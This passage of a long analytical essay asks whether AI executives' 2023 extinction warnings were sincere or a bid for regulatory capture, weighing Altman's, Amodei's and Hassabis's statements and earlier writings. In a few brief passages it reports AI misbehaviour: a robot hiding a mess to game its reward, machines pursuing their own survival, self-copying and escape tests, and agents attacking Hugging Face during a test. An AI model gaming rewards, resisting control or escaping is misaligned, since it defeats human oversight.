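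In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason, Yandle wrote that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?" but also showed him to be a potential bootlegger, since OpenAI would help to set its rivals' standards. He noted that Microsoft and Google soon asked for regulation too. He also worried that companies working closely with regulators would learn about each other's products and then compete less.

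Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for Econlib, went further on the same facts. They said that Altman was "practically courting policymakers for protection" under the guise of public concern. They argued that the cost of building large models already made it hard to enter the market, and that requiring a licence would make it virtually impossible. As evidence of his motives, they cited that OpenAI stood to profit and that he had been vague about the danger. But Altman might also have been vague because he was afraid and did not know what form the harm would take.

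### One man in both roles

Yandle's 1999 article describes the Baptists and the bootleggers as "two distinctly different groups". The R Street Institute, a think tank, keeps this division, casting AI safety advocates as the Baptists. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement alongside such advocates, and each also had a business to run. The dispute is about which role each man played, but each may have played both.

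An executive could sincerely believe his warnings about extinction and still expect to profit from regulation. The closest figure in Yandle's theory is the bootlegger who borrows the Baptists' language, but Yandle's description of bootleggers "in Baptist costumes" suggests that the moral language is a disguise. The theory does not need a separate category for the sincere executive, because it explains why laws pass, and his support helps a law pass whatever his reasons are.

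The theory is weak evidence that the executives were acting out of strategic interest, because almost any rule strict enough to control dangerous AI would be easier for a rich company to follow than for a new one. An executive who feared AI and one who wanted a commercial advantage could therefore ask for the same rule, and both of their companies might gain from it.

Yandle's observation about details is more useful, because it shows where the two kinds of executive would make different requests. A pause in training is a little like a ban on Sunday drinking, since it would have reduced the activity itself. Altman's preference for a licence fits a bootlegger, but it could also fit a sincere executive. His exemption for smaller developers points slightly towards sincerity, because it gave up the easiest gain. Amodei's warning of a slowdown fits a bootlegger badly, because bootleggers don't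 want people to drink less. The theory is weakest as a case against Hassabis, because an international panel that writes reports doesn't keep anyone out of the market.

### What it would take to prove capture

Critics often describe the 2023 proposals as regulatory capture. Stigler's famous article never used that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for proving capture. Someone who alleges it must explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

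It is hard to determine whether licensing AI would serve the public interest. Strict licences may be worth some loss of competition if future models could help terrorists to make a virus, but otherwise that loss would bring no benefit. People also start from very different politics. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator, while Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, want policy to confront capitalist interests. People who hold these two views would probably disagree about whether the same licence served the public.

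Intent and action are easier to establish. Altman plainly meant to change the law when he asked the Senate to create an agency. This part of the standard does not require intent to harm, so a sincere executive could take part in capture by persuading legislators to adopt a bad rule. Similarly, under the 2025 framework, capture need not be a corrupt process.

The licensing proposal does not meet the remaining part of the standard for capture because Congress did not create the agency, so Altman at most attempted capture. A critic could still argue that the warnings helped AI companies in another way, by drawing legislators' attention to future models and away from products already on sale. To prove this, the critic would have to identify a rule on current products that legislators would have passed without the warnings.

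### What researchers have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of influence in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* through 17 expert interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees were mostly American and included a congressional staffer, academics and members of think tanks. None of the people the researchers approached worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy, asked which ones mattered most in AI, and then asked for examples.

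Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers pay attention to. Ordinary advocacy came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. In seven interviews, experts said that policymakers gave the industry weight because of its status. The executives' appearances in 2023 could have influenced policy in several of these ways at once.

Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and few worried about the outcome Stigler described, strict rules that kept competitors out. Some cited attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for its stricter duties. Most did not think the industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about its influence.

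These are the opinions of a small group, and the list of channels may have prompted some of their answers. Still, they suggest that the usual version of the strategic reading is too narrow. An executive who wanted weak rules could have asked for a strict licence on future models, expecting that it would arrive late or never and that current products would stay lightly regulated. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including Andreessen's, because companies and investors can use such accusations to oppose rules that would cost them money.

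More recent work mostly concerns how companies gain influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials must learn about it from the companies they regulate. The senators who questioned Altman would have relied on AI companies for information in this way, whatever his motives. Capture could also come from outside the AI industry. The 2025 framework lists lawyers, media companies and universities among the groups whose interests AI threatens, and a regulator might protect them instead.

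In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways regulatory capture can happen and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and ways of avoiding or disputing existing laws. The researchers call capture an emergency but say their study does not measure how much of it occurs. The most frequent arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Companies usually make these arguments to resist rules, so the study's typical case is quite different from an executive asking the Senate to require licences.

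## The charge that the warnings served the companies

Critics who said in 2023 that warnings of extinction served the AI companies made at least three different accusations. Some said that fear would lead to laws that shut out competitors (entrenchment). Others said that a product able to end the world sounds powerful and therefore valuable (promotion). Still others said that talk of distant catastrophe drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing (diversion). The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguished the same three accusations and called them all clearly false. But the accusations rest on different premises, some of which are true.

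### Entrenchment

In late October 2023, shortly before the British summit on AI safety, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that lobbyists had used this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open source. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) noted that he did not name names.

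On 29 October, the physicist Max Tegmark wrote on X that the arguments of Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and others about existential risk could not be refuted "with snark and corporate lobbying alone", as DailyAI reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones lobbying, and that they were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" (Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*). If they succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would control AI.

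The accusation starts from the premise that the danger is imaginary or much exaggerated. LeCun told the Financial Times that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, since otherwise Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. This may be a fair answer to people who fear machines with ambitions, but it does not address Amodei's worry that a model could help a person make a biological weapon. People with no company to protect also share the fear. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similar permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more.

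LeCun accepted that some exaggerated fears were honest. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, answered Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit a conspiracy of big technology companies. LeCun told Hinton that he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to lock up AI research. LeCun also suggested that the companies themselves had a motive besides money. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he blamed a "superiority complex" that led them to think only they could be trusted with AI, a belief that would be arrogant but sincere.

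The companies would benefit in the way LeCun described only if the fear also produced a binding rule. Altman asked for such a rule, and when Senator Peter Welch told the May hearing that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence and that AI should be the same, Altman called it "a great analogy". But the extinction statement contained no rule, and Hassabis wanted to begin with a panel that writes reports. LeCun's accusation, which he made against both men, therefore fits Altman much better than Hassabis.

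For the charge to hold, the rule must also hurt rivals more than the leading companies. LeCun predicted that open-source AI would be "regulated out of existence". In May, however, OpenAI had explicitly included open-source projects in its proposed exemption for models below a capability threshold, and had called licences and audits "burdensome". This answers LeCun well for the open models of 2023, since even OpenAI's own products fell below the threshold, but less well for models that Meta might publish later. An agency can order a company to stop running a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that the public has already downloaded. A revocable licence would therefore suit OpenAI, which sells access to its models, better than Meta, which gives its models away, though someone who feared the models would also want an agency to have that control.

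Altman was also fairly comfortable with having few competitors. When Senator Cory Booker asked him whether it was dangerous for a handful of companies to dominate AI, Altman said he expected that only a small number would be able to build the most advanced models, and he saw "benefits and danger" in this. The benefit was having fewer companies to watch carefully. He added that there should be enough to give consumers a choice. Critics could reasonably quote this answer against him, though the reason he gave was safety.

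Finally, the charge holds only if the executives asked for regulation in order to shut out their rivals. In his published remarks, LeCun pointed to companies that stood to gain, but not to a document or conversation in which anyone stated this aim. Hassabis denied it two days later. In NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and listed the risks that concerned him: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by people with bad intentions, and, in the longer term, AGI that its makers could not control. He wanted to discuss rules early and not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

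Hassabis's denial is worth little, because someone guilty of the charge would also have denied it. His list of risks is more interesting because it includes a safety reason for restricting some open models. He described misuse as a question of proliferation and of who has access to AI systems, and publishing a model gives everyone access. He did not reassure LeCun that open models would be left alone, so the two men may have disagreed less about what regulation would do than about whether it was necessary.

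### Promotion

The charge that the warnings were promotional predates the executives' appearances in Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cited a March column in which Brian Merchant wrote that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about the power of AI was good marketing for an executive like Altman. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* cited as an example a post in which Altman called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history.

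A product capable of ending the world would have to be powerful, but customers don't necessarily want that kind of power. A company choosing software to answer its customers' emails wants to know whether the software handles refunds correctly, which a warning about extinction doesn't address. Investors are a more plausible audience for such warnings because they are buying a share of what the technology may become.

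HeraldNet's *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself* gives the example of Hassabis and Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind. When they first approached investors such as Peter Thiel more than a decade earlier, they talked openly about the existential threat and still got the money they needed. The warning may not have helped them, since the investors may have paid for the prospect of AGI and put up with the talk of danger. The story also makes it harder to argue that Hassabis only began talking about the threat in 2023, when Google needed to sell a chatbot.

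The charge also depends on the publicity helping the companies more than it hurts them. Warning that a product may be lethal could lead to lawsuits, nervous customers or a ban. LeCun himself complained that the three executives were helping people who wanted highly advanced AI banned. But the executives reduced these risks by warning mainly about future systems. Altman told the senators that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released "vastly outweigh the risks", and that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". A good salesman would say this to praise the current product and make future ones sound awe-inspiring, but so would someone who honestly thought that GPT-4 was safe and its successors might not be.

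He also told the senators that OpenAI was so short of the chips that run its models that it would prefer people to use its products less. If so, the company had little reason that spring to use warnings to attract more ChatGPT users, although it still needed investors to pay for more chips.

### Diversion

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, had objected to the pause letter in March 2023 because they thought its hypothetical dangers distracted from the harm that AI companies were already doing. That autumn, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, called belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" without scientific support and said large technology companies were using it to promote their products and strengthen their position. Business Insider gave copyright theft and lost jobs as examples of the neglected harms. According to an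 essay in Undark, action against extinction would amount to vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would cost far less than undoing AI's effects on work, inequality and the environment.

The executives did not dispute that AI was already causing harm. Hassabis listed near-term harms first. Altman told Senator Hawley that personalised disinformation was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. The executives would probably have disagreed with Whittaker about how serious these harms were and who should pay for them.

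The charge also assumes that attention to extinction reduces attention to other concerns about AI. This may be true of newspapers, which have limited space, but it was not true of the May hearing, where senators asked about elections, songwriters, local news, privacy and the safety of children. Senator Amy Klobuchar said her office had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a Minnesota polling place, and the response sent voters to a made-up address. However, this was only one hearing, and it took place two weeks before the extinction statement. A better test would compare bills and hearings in the months before and after the statement.

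The companies would gain from diverting attention to future harms if laws about present harms would cost them more. This is plausible, because a duty to pay artists for training data would have applied to products already on sale, while Altman's licence would not. But that does not show that anyone issued the warnings to avoid such a duty. Whittaker said that the companies were using an ideology, which they could do even if the people who held it, including some of their own executives, were sincere. The warnings may therefore have diverted attention even if the three men did not give them for that reason.

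### Different motives, different conduct

An executive would need to behave differently depending on which benefit he wanted.

| Version | What he needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | A binding rule that is harder for rivals to meet | Asking for no rule, or for one that slows only the leaders |
| Promotion | Loud warnings that customers and investors hear | Playing down the danger before a large audience |
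| Diversion | Talk about the future, with or without a law | Turning the discussion back to present harms |

Signing the extinction statement could promote a product or distract the public, but did little by itself to keep out competitors. A licensing requirement could keep them out, but would do little by itself for promotion or distraction. An executive who wanted one to block rivals could have asked for it quietly, without mentioning extinction. If he wanted only a distraction, he would be content for Congress to debate licensing for years without ever requiring it.

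At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Blumenthal gave Altman an opportunity to talk about extinction. He read out Altman's 2015 statement calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman answered that GPT-4 would eliminate some jobs and create better ones, and that he was "very optimistic" about the jobs of the future.

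Marcus objected that employment was not Altman's worst fear and said it was "germane to find out" what was, so Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Hendrix records that Altman went back to jobs for a few sentences before giving his answer about significant harm to the world and adding that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He neither mentioned extinction nor took back what he had written in 2015. He had not hidden his concern about extinction, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks AI will bring lots of great new jobs* pointed out that he had called it the worst case earlier in 2023, in an interview with StrictlyVC, a publication about venture capital.

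Diversion is the worst explanation of this exchange. A senator gave Altman an opening to discuss the end of humanity, and he chose to discuss employment, one of the subjects that the warnings supposedly crowd out. Promotion explains the exchange only slightly better, since he toned down the danger in front of his largest audience. A critic could reply that he kept the dramatic version for investors and reassured everyone else, and the StrictlyVC interview is consistent with that. Entrenchment is harder to judge. Altman passed up the best argument for a licence, but he may have thought that senators would not take advice from someone who predicted human extinction. Someone who was truly frightened could have made the same calculation. The exchange is therefore modest evidence against promotion and diversion, but it hardly helps distinguish entrenchment from concern.

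Critics often combined versions of this charge, and a company can indeed benefit in several ways at once. But if critics treat a call for strict rules as evidence that executives want a cartel, and the absence of such a call as evidence that they want a distraction, any position the executives take will count against them. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch, who contrasted the extinction statement's request for risk mitigation with a pause, which she said would risk freezing OpenAI's lead. The pause proposed in the March letter covered only models more advanced than GPT-4, so rivals could have used the time to catch up.

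### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

Late in 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to get rules that would disadvantage open models. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

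The accusation was the same as in 2023, but the warning was now about an event rather than a forecast, so people could in principle check it. A company would report a real attack whether it was frightened or scheming, but an honest company would not knowingly exaggerate one. LeCun's charge would have been much stronger if he had shown that Anthropic's account was false, but he only called the study questionable.

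Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Sacks and other critics said that extra scrutiny of these models could amount to regulatory capture. Such scrutiny would be closer to what LeCun had predicted than anything OpenAI proposed in 2023, when it wanted to exempt open-source projects below its threshold. Amodei argued that a developer who has released a model cannot withdraw it, update its safeguards or prevent misuse, which is true whoever profits from the argument. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Chinese progress on open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. The company did not explain how such a framework would treat open-weight models.

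The accusations became more frequent in September, when Amodei proposed in an essay that the industry improve its models more slowly. One reason he gave was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test in July. Altman and Hassabis supported him. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replied with Stigler's view that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. But the truckers and airlines in Stigler's examples benefited from rules against newcomers, so his theory applies to a limit on the leaders' own progress only if the limit would hold back their rivals more.

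Several critics pointed to Anthropic's financial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, with claims of a $30 trillion market. He allowed that Amodei's concern could be genuine, but added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, made the charge of promotion more bluntly, describing existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department.

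The coming share sale was new evidence of a financial interest. In 2023 critics could say only that frightening talk made AI companies sound valuable, but now there was a date on which Anthropic's owners would learn what investors would pay. Investors might also pay less, however, for a company whose chief executive wanted to limit how fast its main product improved. The warnings would work best as promotion if investors believed them but didn't expect the limit to become law. Karpf's point about the delay is fair, since postponing the sale would have been a costly signal of concern. Going ahead with the sale is weaker evidence about sincerity, because an executive who accepted the race argument would want the money to keep the company at the frontier.

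The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* accepted that Amodei might have "some benevolent intentions" but argued that his proposals would create a cartel. It offered more specific evidence than LeCun had. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, and the magazine claimed that the likely evaluators had ties to him. It noted that METR, a research organisation that says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of that charity, now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Anthropic had also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. These connections are good reasons to want a regulator to choose the evaluators, but they are much weaker evidence about why Amodei wanted evaluators. People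 who worry about AI safety have tended to have social, financial and family ties to each other.

China's state-run Global Times applied the entrenchment charge to countries, saying the plan would hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In the United States, Mark Zuckerberg objected that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

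Amodei answered the entrenchment charge in a post on X addressed to the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. His example was SB 53, a California law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also said that Anthropic's preferred way of pacing would restrain the very best models but not those catching up, which would hurt the leading companies' business.

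If the rules worked as Amodei described, they would shrink Anthropic's lead, which would make them a strange way to entrench the company. They would still give it some protection, because a challenger that caught up would face the same limit and could not easily pull ahead. Their effect also depends on the final text, as Amodei half admitted when he spoke of Anthropic's "preferred implementation". OpenAI likewise made the easy statement that a federal framework should not entrench incumbents.

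An email that came out in the case of Musk v. Altman reveals more about Altman's attitude to competitors. Altman sent it to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it. Altman wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers, and to do it before the start-up Stability or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email does not mention regulation, and his method was nearly the opposite of the one LeCun accused him of, because he planned to deter rivals by giving a model away. But it shows that Altman was thinking about how to keep competitors out seven months before he asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

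## What the three executives wrote before commercial success

Altman publicly warned about AI long before his October 2022 email about deterring competitors. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he described superhuman machines as a threat to human survival. Amodei and Hassabis also discussed the dangers of AI years before their companies had chatbots to sell. These dates support a simple defence of all three men, which is that an executive who gave the same warning before he had a product can't have given it to protect the product.

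The defence based on the executives' early statements is strongest on whether they believed what they said in 2023. It also partly answers the worry about motivated reasoning, because a belief an executive held before he had a company cannot have grown out of his stake in it. The defence is weaker on motive, and it works only for an executive whose early statements resemble his 2023 ones, which is much truer of Altman than of Hassabis.

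### Altman's two essays

Altman was head of Y Combinator when he published two essays on AI on his blog in 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, a claim Senator Blumenthal read back to him eight years later. He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen, but that a virus would probably leave some people alive, while a superhuman machine might kill everyone.

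Altman thought such a machine was more likely to wipe people out through indifference than through malice. It would be pursuing some other goal, and most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do without ill will towards the bacteria. He also explained how a machine might come to pursue its own survival. Programmers usually give a learning program a "fitness function", a measure that the program tries to increase. Someone might one day choose survival and reproduction as the measure, and even if nobody did, surviving would help a machine achieve most other goals. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, Altman had learned that programs often satisfy their fitness function in ways that nobody predicted.

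He recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He wrote that humanity might not survive the development of such machines. He was much less sure about timing, and said it was difficult to have strong opinions about whether they were ten or a hundred years away. He conceded that researchers had made little progress on learning and creativity, which seemed the hardest parts. But he thought it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept that the machines would be dangerous and then dismiss them as impossible or very far off.

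Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, asked the American government and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman machines. He generally thought that governments regulated technology too much, but made an exception "when the survival of humanity is in question". The United States would need a new agency, he wrote, because the government had lost the trust of the technology industry. He wanted regulation to do five things:

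1. Observe progress. Governments would look around the world for groups that were training an advanced machine intelligence or already getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do.
2. Require safeguards during development. Past a certain point, companies might have to work on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
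3. Restrict the first superhuman machine. Its operating rules would forbid it to harm humanity. It would look for other such machines but take no action against them, and would otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Fund research and development by groups that followed the rules, especially research on safety.
5. Work out a longer-term plan for living with such machines, perhaps by merging people with them.

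Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build the restrictions in the third item. He also doubted that the safeguards in the second would stop anything except accidents.

### The same proposal eight years later?

Altman's requests of May 2023, to the Senate and in OpenAI's post on superintelligence, have a good deal in common with the essay.

| Subject | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new American agency, with similar rules in other countries | A new American agency, and eventually an international one |
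| Permission to develop | None needed | A licence, which the agency could withdraw |
| Where strict rules begin | "Beyond a certain checkpoint" | Above a threshold of capability or computation |
| Outside checks | Regulators see what systems can do, and outsiders review some code | Independent experts audit the company and its models |
| Limits on the system | The first superhuman machine may do almost nothing except detect others | A model must pass safety tests, such as whether it can copy itself and escape |
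| Disclosure | Companies keep their methods to themselves | No request for a duty to disclose training data |
| Public money | Funding for groups that follow the rules | None among the rules he listed for Senator Kennedy |

In 2015, when he had no AI products to exempt, Altman already wanted strict rules to begin at a checkpoint. Critics later found it suspicious that the strict rules in the 2023 proposal began at a threshold above anything OpenAI was selling. Altman also wrote in 2015 that companies "shouldn't have to disclose how they're doing what they're doing", and in 2023 he did not join Marcus in asking for a duty to disclose training data. As an investor in start-ups, he may have had commercial reasons for his 2015 view on disclosure, but they didn't come from ChatGPT.

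The licence in Altman's 2023 proposal was new, because nothing in his 2015 essay would have let an agency forbid a company to start work. It is also the part of the proposal best suited to keeping out competitors, and a critic can point out that Altman added it after OpenAI had taken the lead. But in 2015 he thought superhuman machines were probably decades away, and by 2023 he thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. Someone sincerely worried about AI would want stricter rules as the danger came closer, so the licence's late appearance does little to show whether he was acting from concern or strategic interest.

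Altman was also relaxed about international competition in 2015. He wrote that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome American companies' head start and talent, in reply to people who feared that it would slow those companies down and let another country build the first superhuman machine. He did want rules to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", a phrase that leaves open who decides which is which. The promise of public money could also have helped a laboratory like OpenAI, which his emails show he was planning later in 2015.

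Still, Altman seems to have had little to gain from the essays when he wrote them. He was funding start-ups, and he expected the rules to work partly by frightening investors, since most venture firms don't want to break major laws. The essays were also close to cheap talk, a statement that has no consequences for the speaker whether or not it is true, because the machines were far off and he wanted the rules to cause "minimal drag on innovation".

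### "Great companies"

In an interview at an Airbnb conference in 2015, Altman said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) repeats the remark from Business Insider, along with Altman's statements that he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research and development if he were President Obama, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research.

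The joke fits neither reading well. If Altman really expected the end of the world, he might have been less cheerful about the companies, though people do joke about things that frighten them. He would also have had little reason to mention the danger if he was inventing it. The remark at least shows that he did not see the danger as a reason to stay out of the business. His investment also gave him a small financial interest in public worry about AI, several months before OpenAI existed.

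Altman's statements at OpenAI's launch in December are harder to reconcile with his essays. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes an interview in which Steven Levy asked him whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman said he expected that it would, and that it would be open source and usable by everyone. When Levy asked about an evil user, Altman answered that many AIs in many hands would probably stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest.

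Alexander objected that this assumed somebody would control the machine, whereas the danger in Bostrom's book and Altman's own essay was a machine that nobody controlled. He imagined two researchers, Dr Good, who spends years testing her design, and Dr Amoral, who does no testing. If Dr Good publishes her work, Dr Amoral can download it and switch it on first. The objection depends on AI improving rapidly to superhuman level and being difficult to control. Alexander thought openness makes more sense if AI improves slowly and stays manageable. Altman had allowed for both fast and slow improvement in his essay.

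Alexander wrote that Altman and Musk, two of OpenAI's founders, were among the people he knew to have read Bostrom and to be deeply concerned. He suspected that OpenAI was an act of desperation in a race that careless teams were winning. But Altman's fear did not settle which policy he would favour, since he wanted to give superhuman AI to everyone in 2015 and wanted an agency to license it in 2023. Something other than the fear must have changed, whether his estimate of the technology, his company's interests or both.

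### Amodei's caution

At the end of the second essay, Altman thanked seven people, "especially Dario" Amodei, for reading drafts. Amodei had therefore read a detailed argument about human extinction, and a plan for regulating AI, six years before he co-founded Anthropic. The acknowledgment shows only that he knew the argument well, not that he agreed with it.

Amodei's best-known early work on the subject is much calmer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), written while he was at Google Brain, described five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Its running example was a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter. If its reward depended on seeing no mess, it might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. It might also put a wet mop into an electrical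 outlet while learning how to clean.

The introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. Amodei and colleagues thought that researchers could discuss accidents without such extreme scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They expected AI to be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity". In their conclusion they called small accidents "a very concrete threat" and said that the risk of larger ones was harder to gauge. Neither section mentions extinction, and they asked for experiments rather than a regulator.

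On its own, the paper is poor evidence that Amodei feared a catastrophe, but his interviews explain some of what it leaves out. He told Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, that he had read Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, and found them thought-provoking. He accepted that "we may face these extreme scenarios eventually". He described his disagreement with people who worked on those scenarios as "more tactical", because he wanted problems he could test on existing systems and hoped the results would also help explain more powerful ones.

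Amodei traced his interest in safety to ordinary failures. Speech recognisers trained on American accents did terribly on others, and Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas. A marketing story about godlike machines would be unlikely to start from such failures. The paper earned Google some good publicity, but the press praised its moderation, with headlines that Amodei remembered as "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns".

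Amodei was franker about extinction the next year, when he was working on safety at OpenAI. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he gave the example of an AGI that is running the stock market or the economy before it has learned to do so well. He said that at the extreme it could destroy humanity, and he saw no reason in principle why that couldn't happen. He considered this a "tail risk", meaning an improbable but very bad outcome, rather than the likely or default one. He put the chance that safety would turn out to be manageable at perhaps more than half, but added that nobody would call a fire alarm overblown because the smoke turned out to come from a barbecue.

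He also worried that a disturbed person, an organisation or a state might deliberately misuse a safe AGI. He built his 2023 Senate testimony around a danger of this kind, biological weapons, so that concern was not new. He had also already given one of his reasons for building powerful AI when he told Wiblin that OpenAI thought people had to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety. Anthropic later made much the same argument for itself.

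His position on slowing AI progress changed, however. In 2017 he said that he was not trying to slow it and that his work might even speed it up a little. In 2023 he told senators that a substantial slowdown might be a necessary result of strict standards. By then he ran an AI company, so the later position was less convenient for him and is somewhat better evidence of concern than the earlier one.

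### What belongs to Hassabis and what belongs to Legg

Of DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg made most of the striking early statements of fear about AI, though people sometimes credit that fear to the founders jointly. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence*, which he finished before the company existed, Legg (2008) worked on the mathematics of an ideal intelligent agent and ended by considering what superintelligence would mean for the world.

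In a 2011 interview, which NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* places a year after DeepMind's founding, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He gave even odds that human-level AI would arrive by 2028. He said he didn't know how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction within a year or so of reaching human level, but put it at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He also feared that secret panic among companies and governments might start an arms race.

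Hassabis must have heard these views, since he chose to found a company with a man who held them, but he did not necessarily share them. HeraldNet reports that the two men spoke openly about the existential threat with early investors such as Peter Thiel. This is the best evidence that Hassabis shared the views, but it is a later account of private meetings. When Hassabis told a Stanford audience about his 2010 pitch, he mentioned only AI's benefits. McDowell (2026) reports that step one was to "solve intelligence" and step two was to use it to solve everything else.

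After Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Hassabis mostly reassured people about AI. 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reported that year that he had arranged for the board to consider AI's dangers. But TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers* quoted him as saying that "any kind of technology that we need to worry about" was many, many decades away. The Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?* reported that almost two years after the sale he gave much the same estimate for human-level AI, though he accepted that AI raised ethical questions.

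He also wrote a short essay, *General Purpose Learning Machines*, with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015). They said that they had long argued for taking the safety and ethics of AI very seriously. They then complained of "doomsday images" in the media, and wrote that human-level AI was not around the corner and would take a generation of researchers. One of the three had recently named AI as the century's greatest risk, but nothing in the essay suggests this.

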